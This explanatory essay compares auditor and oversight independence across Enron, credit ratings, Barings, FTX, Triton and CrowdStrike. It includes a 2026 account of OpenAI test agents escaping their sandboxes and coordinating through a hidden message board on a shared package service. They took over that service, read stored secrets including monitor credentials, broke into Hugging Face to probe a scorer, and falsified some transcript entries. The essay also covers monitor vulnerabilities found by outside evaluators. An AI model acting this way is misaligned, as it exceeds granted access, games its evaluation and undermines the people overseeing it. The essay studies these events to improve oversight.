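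Enron had paid Andersen $27 million for consulting in addition to its audit fees, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). The newspaper quoted Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, who thought there was not yet enough information to tell whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgement. Fox News (2015) describes documents that congressional investigators obtained about a meeting Andersen held in February 2001. At the meeting, Andersen estimated that its fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and concluded that it could manage the risks of Enron's business practices. Andersen kept Enron as a client, even after an Enron employee told Andersen officials that August that she had serious concerns about deals Enron kept off its books.

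The Andersen case fits DeAngelo's theory that the prospect of future fees makes an auditor dependent. It fits her conclusion about firm size less well, because Andersen had many other clients to lose in a scandal and still did not drop this one or stand up to it. We cannot tell from one case how often large firms make this choice.

The U.S. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under the Act, a firm that audits a public company may not also:

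- keep the company's books or design its financial information systems;
- value its assets or do its actuarial work;
- run its internal audit, manage it or handle its personnel matters;
- act as its broker, investment adviser or investment banker;
- provide legal services, or expert services unrelated to the audit.

Some other services, including most tax advice, are allowed if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The Act also put this committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, in charge of hiring and paying the auditor. The partners who lead and review an audit must hand it over after five years. A firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year.

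Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the auditing profession largely regulated itself. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, investigate them and set penalties. It did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had testified in favour of this. Companies also continued to pay their own auditors.

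Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in a 2002 article that the Act did not address unconscious bias, according to a summary on Management And Accounting Web. They doubted that making auditors disclose conflicts of interest would help much, because investors cannot work out how much to discount a biased opinion and disclosure might make auditors more biased.

### Consulting fees and the quality of audits

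From early 2001, US companies had to publish what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services, which gave researchers a new way to study the effect of consulting. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) compared these fees with signs that managers had adjusted their companies' profits.

One sign was a profit that only just met or beat expectations. Another was the size of a company's discretionary accruals, the part of its profit that depends on managers' estimates. If a company expects customers to leave $10 million of bills unpaid but records only $8 million, its reported profit is $2 million higher. Researchers estimate the normal size of such adjustments for that kind of company and treat the rest as discretionary.

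Frankel and colleagues found that companies with higher consulting fees showed more of both signs, while those with higher audit fees showed less of both. Share prices also fell slightly when companies disclosed high consulting fees.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Clients have reason to resist this warning because it can deter lenders. DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between an auditor's willingness to give the warning and the consulting fees, audit fees or total fees it received. They concluded that auditors fear lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they value the fees.

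Both results may be right. If a company goes bankrupt soon after its auditor gave no warning, the failure is obvious and investors may sue, whereas a generous estimate of unpaid bills may never attract attention. The risk of exposure could therefore protect independence in one case but not the other. Alternatively, the second study's measure may have been too imprecise. Lim and Tan (2008), in *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, mention this as one possible reason some studies found no link.

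All of these studies have the weakness that companies choose how much consulting to buy. A company in the middle of a merger may need a lot of advice and also have to make unusual accounting estimates. It would then pay high consulting fees and report large accruals even if its auditor was completely independent. Researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure, such as size and growth.

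In a study of Australian companies in financial distress, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher consulting fees gave fewer going-concern warnings. The fees may have made the auditors reluctant to warn. But a company that is about to fail may also cut its spending on advice, which alone would produce the same correlation. The accounting profession offers a third explanation, that consultants learn things about the company that help the auditors judge it accurately and so give fewer false warnings.

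*Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* (Biswas, Griffin and Lont, 2025) examines the same question with data that extend well beyond the Act. Around 2002, higher consulting fees went with fewer going-concern warnings and more restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. The later trends in both measures were consistent with better audits. The result from around 2002 agrees with Frankel and colleagues about the period before the reforms took hold, but conflicts with DeFond and colleagues' result on going-concern warnings.

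The ban on consulting may not explain the later improvement, because inspections, partner rotation and the new role of audit committees arrived at about the same time, as did the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which showed other audit firms what could happen to them. It is therefore easier for Biswas and colleagues, or anyone else, to show that things improved after the Act than to show which part of it was responsible.

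### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Rating agencies, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, can face the same conflict as auditors. Standard and Poor's (S&P) originally charged the investors who used its ratings, but in July 1974 it began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. In an earlier summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues estimated that the rise saved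 an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

This is a better comparison than most studies of audit fees can make. Economic changes in the 1970s, such as a recession or an oil crisis, should have affected both agencies' opinions of the same bond, so Moody's ratings provide an estimate of what S&P's ratings would have been without the switch. That estimate could be wrong if something else changed at S&P alone in 1974.

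The rise also occurred only among bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, those that probably earned S&P higher fees or had lower credit quality. If S&P had become more optimistic in general, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

But higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, a 2014 article in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, examines the same change and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier. Higher ratings from these agencies also predicted higher profits. The proposed reason is that companies share more private information with agencies they hire. If so, S&P may have been too pessimistic about some bonds before 1974 because it knew too little about them.

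The two studies' findings are compatible. Closer contact may have given the agency better information about every issuer and also made it more generous to those that paid the most. The conflict of interest can become serious. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over their inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities, which contributed to the financial crisis.

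Having investors pay for ratings again would not necessarily make the ratings neutral. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants who rated companies for an investor shifted their ratings to suit the investor's position. The shift was smaller when the companies had sophisticated investors who might notice it. An investor who already owns a bond has as much reason as its issuer to want a high rating. The pool that paid the auditors in Gujarat had no such interest in the result.

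### Inspecting the auditors

The Gujarat rechecks are the best available evidence that inspecting auditors helps, though they were introduced together with three other changes. In financial auditing, by contrast, the PCAOB's staff usually review an audit firm's files to see whether it gathered enough evidence, and do not audit the client again. The PCAOB (2026) report on BDO, for example, has separate parts for inadequately supported audit opinions, other breaches of the rules, problems with independence, and quality control.

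These reports do not show how good the average audit is, because inspectors mostly select audits they expect to be risky. A fall in the number of problems over time also does not prove that inspection works, because firms may learn what inspectors look for and improve only that.

A fairer test would compare inspected audit firms with similar uninspected ones over the same period. It would judge their work by an outcome the inspectors do not score, such as later restatements.

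### Changing auditors by rule

The two arguments for compulsory rotation are that an auditor who will soon lose the client anyway has less future income to protect, and that a replacement may notice what the old auditor missed or ignored.

Recent figures seem to support the second argument. According to the PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), about 3% of companies made a major restatement each year between 2005 and 2024. Just under 30% of these restatements followed a change of auditor in the previous year, although only 11% of companies change auditors in a typical year. These averages imply that roughly 8% of companies with a new auditor made a major restatement, compared with about 2.4% of the rest.

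New auditors may well find old mistakes, but these companies changed auditors for reasons of their own. A company with bad accounts is more likely to argue with its auditor or to have its auditor resign, and it might have had to correct its accounts whoever audited it next. Compulsory rotation would make healthy companies change auditors too, and their new auditors would probably find much less. The new auditors would also know less about the business at first than the ones they replaced. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should keep the same client for longer than a year where learning its accounts is expensive.

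Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years at a plant, yet auditors still reported far too many pollution readings as within the legal limit. The term limit was not enough because a firm that had to leave one plant needed another to hire it, and plants preferred lenient auditors. The term limit may still have had some effect, but there was no group of plants without it for comparison.

### Which features have the best support

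The best-supported arrangement is the combination Duflo and colleagues tested, in which the audited party neither chooses nor pays the auditor and someone else repeats part of the auditor's work. It is the only one for which a randomised experiment has traced how changing auditors' incentives affects their reports and then the conduct they audit. The S&P study adds evidence from a different industry that the source of payment matters. The laboratory work suggests that a neutral fee is not enough if the auditor still feels attached to the client, which is a reason to change how auditors are selected as well.

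Rechecking works best when there is something definite to check. A second auditor can count the boxes that an AI purchasing agent claims to have received, just as an engineering college can measure dust. An opinion, such as whether a company will survive, is much harder to recheck, so it matters more that the auditor who gave it had no stake in the answer.

The evidence for banning auditors from consulting for their clients is weaker, because the studies disagree and the companies in them chose how much consulting to buy. A ban still makes sense for services such as bookkeeping, where the auditor would later have to review its own work. Changing auditors regularly has the least support, at least when the client still chooses the replacement.

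Cost does not seem to have been a strong objection to the full package in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated its costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but they warned that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

Even so, the state adopted only part of the reforms. The regulator's leaders approved them in 2012, and the court gave its permission in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that nobody had started to recheck readings on site by 2019. Officials themselves examined the auditors' reports. 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The experiment did not test this reduced version.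 By Duflo and colleagues' reasoning, a plant could still pay its assigned auditor privately for a favourable report.

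## Cases in which controls or records could be changed from below

Some people and programs can change a record, or the control itself, without anyone's help, whereas a polluting plant in Gujarat needed a lenient auditor to get a false reading on paper. Evidence about such failures comes mostly from official inquiries, court filings and companies' own reports, because nobody can let a bank or a refinery fail as an experiment. The same questions apply to each case: whether enforcement, resource control or observation failed, who could change it, who outside could have noticed, how long discovery took, and what people changed afterwards.

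### Barings

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed on February 26, 1995, after Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore, lost more than twice the bank's capital. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that Leeson's job was to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by trading on both at once. This looked safe because a gain on one exchange would roughly cancel a loss on the other. But Leeson also made unauthorized bets on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices.

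Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank, could hide his losses because he also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. According to Kong's *Collapse of Barings*, he used account 88888, which he had opened in July 1992 to record trading errors by inexperienced staff. The hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, then reached £827 million in the first weeks of 1995. Closing the remaining contracts brought the total to £927 million. The official inquiry's findings are in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and the Chancellor summarized them to Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

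Observation failed because Leeson controlled the records in Singapore and could falsify trades. Resource control also failed, even though he could not have altered a funding limit kept in London. Most of the money for his losses came from London, where managers set no limit and nobody checked whether his requests matched known trades. The managers seem to have thought they were lending the money to clients, but they did not ask why those clients had borrowed more than £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million.

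Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in the summer of 1994 and recommended that Leeson stop running the back office. According to Kong, the bank kept him in both jobs because of his experience and the profits he seemed to be making. The external auditor of the Singapore subsidiary described its controls as satisfactory. When an auditor found a discrepancy in January 1995, Leeson invented a trade to explain it and supported the story with a doctored document. The Singapore exchange also warned Barings that month about the volume of his trading, and senior managers assured the exchange that the bank had enough assets.

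The internal auditors had found and reported the weakness, as DeAngelo's definition of audit quality requires, but they could not make anyone act. The bank's draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after setting aside the same amount for bonuses, so managers who expected a bonus had a reason not to question the profits. The hidden losses for that year alone came to £185 million.

Leeson's scheme lasted two years and seven months. On February 23, 1995, a settlements clerk on secondment from London noticed a discrepancy and asked him about it. Leeson fled that night, and his colleagues found the account the next day. Discovery by the end of 1994 could have saved the bank, which then had about £350 million of capital, enough to absorb the £200 million it had lost.

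The inquiry put more blame on people who had not done their jobs properly than on the complexity of the trading. Its lessons for managers included segregating duties and quickly fixing weaknesses that internal auditors find. The Bank of England accepted 17 recommendations, and Singapore changed its law to license futures traders and monitor them more closely.

### FTX

An employee deceived the owners of Barings. In the case of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, US regulators alleged that the majority owner, Sam Bankman-Fried, had himself ordered the exception to the exchange's controls. He also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange.

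FTX let customers trade with borrowed money, and it advertised software that limited the risk. Suppose a customer puts up $100 and borrows $900 to buy $1,000 of bitcoin. If the price falls by 5%, only $50 of the customer's money is left. The software would sell the bitcoin around then, before the loss exceeded the customer's $100 and fell on someone else.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US markets regulator, sued after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) alleges that FTX's code exempted Alameda from the exchange's automatic sales under all conditions. A separate setting let Alameda trade with money it did not have. Alameda still had a borrowing limit, but at least once when it reached that limit, Bankman-Fried told FTX executives to raise it to many tens of billions of dollars, a level Alameda would probably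 never exceed.

Enforcement therefore worked as designed for everyone else, but the limit on Alameda could be edited. Alameda didn't need to break into anything, because the person who wanted the exception could give orders to the people who wrote the code. The control lacked the kind of independence that depends on who has power over its staff. A mathematical proof that the software followed its specification would not have helped if the specification included the exemption.

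Outsiders had little to check. FTX customers could see their deposits on its website, even when the dollars were in Alameda's bank accounts. Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022) reports that Bankman-Fried told Congress in May 2022 that the risk software was "safe, tested and conservative", without mentioning the exemption. According to a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), he also told investors that Alameda got no special treatment.

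News reports of the SEC's complaint give different dates for the instruction to let Alameda run a negative balance. *How SBF allegedly used his hedge fund as his "personal piggy bank"* (del Valle, 2022) dates it to August 2019, and Cyprus Mail dates it to mid-2020. The arrangement therefore lasted between two and a half and three and a quarter years. By the end, more than $8 billion of customers' assets were missing.

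FTX US Derivatives, the part of the group registered with the CFTC, seems to have behaved differently. It kept its own bank accounts and, as far as the CFTC knew, properly separated its customers' money. Outside supervision may explain the difference, but FTX had bought the company only in October 2021, so it may already have had better practices.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. The exchange never reopened, so nobody had to repair its software.

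### The Triton attack

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with software later named Triton. A safety controller monitors a plant for dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure, and shuts the equipment down if they occur. Engineers keep it separate from the computers that run the plant day to day so that a fault in those computers cannot also disable the protection.

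These Schneider Electric controllers had a physical key switch. In one position they ran their existing program, and in another they also accepted a new one. Someone had left the key in the position that allowed reprogramming, so intruders who had already entered the plant's network could change the safety program remotely. If the key had been in the first position, someone would have had to stand at the controller to change the program.

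The plant escaped disaster partly by luck. Each controller had three processors that compared their results to guard against faulty parts. The intruders' changes made a comparison fail, and the controllers shut the plant down, as designed, in June and again in August. People first blamed an ordinary fault, and investigators found the intrusion only after the August shutdown, about two months after the first. If the changes had caused no fault, the plant could have kept running while outsiders controlled its safety system.

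The attack put enforcement at risk, and observation had also failed. Anyone who opened the cabinet could see the key's position, but no alarm or routine inspection prompted anyone to turn it back. Schneider Electric afterwards advised customers to leave the key in the running position except during programming, to set an alarm for when it was in any other position, and to isolate the safety network. In 2022 the US Department of Justice made public an indictment of an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

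### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From May to July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI repeatedly got around the controls meant to isolate them. In July, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises what happened, and a longer technical report gives a timeline.

Some of the agents were in training and others were taking tests. The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and was meant to have no contact with the internet or the other agents. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that stored software packages and could reach the internet. The agents shared one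 set of credentials that let them both read from and write to the service.

A service that every agent can write to also lets agents send each other messages, a risk Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about for shared mechanisms in general. The agents began to leave each other notes, and later found flaws in the service that gave them access to the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **May 12** | An agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a file |
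| **May 26** | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| **Late May** | An internal team notices an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| **June 26** | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| **June 27** | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| **July 4–7** | The service fails, staff discover the intrusion and rebuild the service, and testing resumes |
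| **July 8** | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| **July 11–13** | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| **July 16** | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| **July 19–20** | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes work by two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. The investigation covered a period and a set of questions agreed with OpenAI. The researchers counted about 1,200 agents on the July message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

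The agents' reasons fit the theory of reward tampering fairly well. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, and some of them were probably impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would also check their methods. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In the technical report, OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions. The scorer did not check their methods, so the effort gained them nothing.

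Isolating the agents was an enforcement measure, and it failed. The limits on each agent's resources also became weaker than they looked, because a group of 1,200 agents on separate tasks could work together and pool their discoveries and computing time.

The records were also at risk. METR found small-scale false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, but OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Records outside OpenAI helped establish what had happened. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service.

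### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI realised on July 20 that its agents were probably behind the break-in, 69 days after the first note on May 12. The team that noticed the messages in late May did not get its observation to the leaders who handled the outage in July. Those leaders discovered the takeover of the package service and repaired the service, but they did not understand the importance of the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

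The June 27 alert is the clearest example. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Staff had the right explanation two weeks before the break-in but decided the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI also had monitoring that might have helped. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and a second model can read this text for signs of cheating or attempts to break out. OpenAI used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

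The estimate is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But the estimate comes from the company whose monitoring failed, and it describes a system that OpenAI expanded after the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff on duty might have judged it as they had judged the one on June 27.

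Even on July 19, responders did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents gained control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. The tool had already raised the alarm, but the agents it was monitoring should not have been able to reach its credentials.

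Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the environment where the tests had run. High-risk work must now run in virtual machines with no direct or indirect internet access, though tasks that need web pages can use a controlled store of saved ones. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have separate network restrictions, so a single fault should not open both. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a program or a compromised service from changing its own network restrictions.

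OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning during all training by reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if the paged staff do not respond.

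The new rules are also meant to settle who may stop a test and who may approve a restart. OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its security, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI concluded that prevention, detection and response each need several controls that are independent of one another, which supports the weaker claim about independence.

Another of its findings supports changing the agents' instructions, which takes little effort. In experiments after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products. But if the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked it, and one agent can share a discovery with all the others.

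### When the monitor caused the failure

CrowdStrike, a security company that helped OpenAI check its findings about the July incident, had caused a much larger disruption two years earlier. Its Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the operating system's kernel, where it can observe other programs closely and is hard for them to disable.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike updated the rules that Falcon uses to recognise attacks. One rule needed 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it was not supposed to use. An ordinary program that does this usually crashes alone, but Falcon was in the kernel, so Windows crashed with it.

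Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The affected computers included many that airlines, hospitals and banks relied on. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they started, before they could receive the correction. People had to repair a large number of them by hand.

No governed system changed anything in this case. Falcon met the requirement that the programs it monitored should not be able to alter it, but this did not protect them from Falcon. CrowdStrike could change Falcon, and its own checking program had a fault and approved the update. Customers could delay new versions of the main software but not updates of this kind, so they could not test the update on a few machines first. The problem was noticed immediately because the machines showed blue screens.

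CrowdStrike afterwards added checks on the number of inputs, began releasing such updates in stages, gave customers more control over when they receive them, and hired outside firms to review its code. Microsoft began working with security companies on ways to run their products outside the kernel. A monitor outside the kernel would be less able to crash the machine, but it might also observe less and be easier to attack.

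The outage shows the risk of giving a monitor more privilege than it needs and of changing every copy at once, but it does not justify letting the governed system control the monitor. Even if an AI agent cannot change the check on its spending, one bad update could make that check refuse every payment at a firm.

### Limits of evidence from failures

We hear about Barings because it collapsed. There may have been many other trading offices in the 1990s where one person ran both trading and settlement and nothing went wrong, and nobody held an inquiry into them. Inquiries into failures can show how common a weakness was among failed banks, but not among surviving ones. Finding poor segregation of duties at nine in ten failed banks would be striking if only two in ten surviving banks had the same weakness, but would mean very little if nine in ten did.

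Selection also affects how long discovery seems to take. Leeson's account lasted 31 months and Alameda's exemption somewhat longer, but both were eventually found. Any schemes still hidden are missing from the record, so the true average could be longer. But false entries that a clerk corrects the next morning rarely reach a public report, and including them would make the average shorter.

Each failure also had several causes, so it is difficult to tell how much the editable control mattered. If Barings had taken the back office away from Leeson in August 1994, it would probably have found his losses while it could still afford them. A funding limit in London might also have saved the bank, as might a stronger Japanese stock market; the market fell sharply after the Kobe earthquake in January 1995. At FTX, customers had sent dollars to Alameda's bank accounts from the beginning, and removing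 the exemption from the code would still have left that money exposed.

The OpenAI incident had at least five contributing causes: impossible tasks, reduced safeguards, a shared service that agents could write to, unknown flaws in that service, and warnings that did not lead anyone to stop the tests. OpenAI changed its approach to most of these at about the same time, so if no similar incident follows, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. It was also hard to separate the effects of the four changes to pollution audits in Gujarat, although the researchers there had a control group.

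People who describe a failure may have an interest in how it looks. OpenAI wrote the only full account of its own incident. The CFTC's complaint presents one side of a lawsuit. Leeson declined to cooperate with the British inquiry, and legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore, so the Board of Banking Supervision could not establish his motives or whether he had acted alone.

Reports of near misses would help with some of these problems, because they include occasions when a control worked. If companies had to report every attempt by an agent to change its own limits, including failed ones, researchers could compare how often different controls held. Companies would also need to report how many agents they ran under each control, since ten attempts among a thousand agents is a much higher rate than ten among a million.

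## Who checks frontier AI developers, and on what terms

AI companies would write most near-miss reports themselves, so checking those reports would require someone outside the company with access to its records. Frontier developers, which build the most capable models, have begun to give outsiders access, mostly by agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary partnerships with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Private groups such as METR also do a lot of this work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

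After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12, but OpenAI has since signed agreements that give outsiders much less access.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR began investigating the Hugging Face incident on July 29, when it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates to be covered. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans for repairs, so METR could report in detail on what the agents did but very little on how well the company had controlled them.

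METR charged no fee, which is its usual policy, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The credits paid for the analysis and did not add to METR's income, so they gave it less reason to please OpenAI than a fee would have.

The investigators' access improved as they worked. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in this data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it,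 including for its own researchers.

The three investigators had six days. To read every transcript, each would have had to finish about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). So they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR caught these agents making mistakes and sometimes adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and it could not rule out that they had lied. A model from another developer would have been less likely to share the attackers' faults, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

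METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR kept the right to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text indicating the removal, and it stated that OpenAI had not.

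OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It said this had affected its judgement in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. METR has no fees at stake, unlike the auditors in DeAngelo's theory, but it could lose access.

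### Testing OpenAI's monitors

At about the same time, from July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI looking for ways to defeat the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions without being monitored.

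The evaluators had access to code, internal documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. These precautions reflect AI companies' worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Attackers can also steal from evaluators. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

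Publication was more restricted than in the incident investigation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it relied on in production, but they had not verified the fixes.

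Publishing an unrepaired weakness in a monitor could help the next agent or intruder, which is a good reason to keep it secret. That reason mostly disappears once the company fixes the weakness. A second visit to test the repairs would have given the public more information than the company's assurance did, even if the details stayed secret.

### The November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three evaluate AI models and the tests that developers use on them. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes as thezvi, quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

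| Assessor | Subject | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo** | Whether models might secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
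| **Transluce** | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Selected models, documents and researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI chose all four organisations. In many cases it also approves the individual researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with the computing power and tools for their tests. If it also pays any of the four, it should publish the amount so that readers can judge how much that organisation would lose by annoying OpenAI.

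METR can decide what to look for within the training run and change direction as it learns more. But OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from them for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides who is interviewed.

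Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list wants to tell Apollo that a model tried to switch off a monitor. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might deter the engineer. If the conversation goes ahead, Apollo can publish what it learned only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

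Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its interpretability tools are supposed to help OpenAI debug its models, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This doesn't make the work less useful, but if Goodfire helps correct a model during training, it should not certify that model later, because it would be reviewing its own work.

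The four agreements do not provide what most people would call employee-like access. METR had suggested in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

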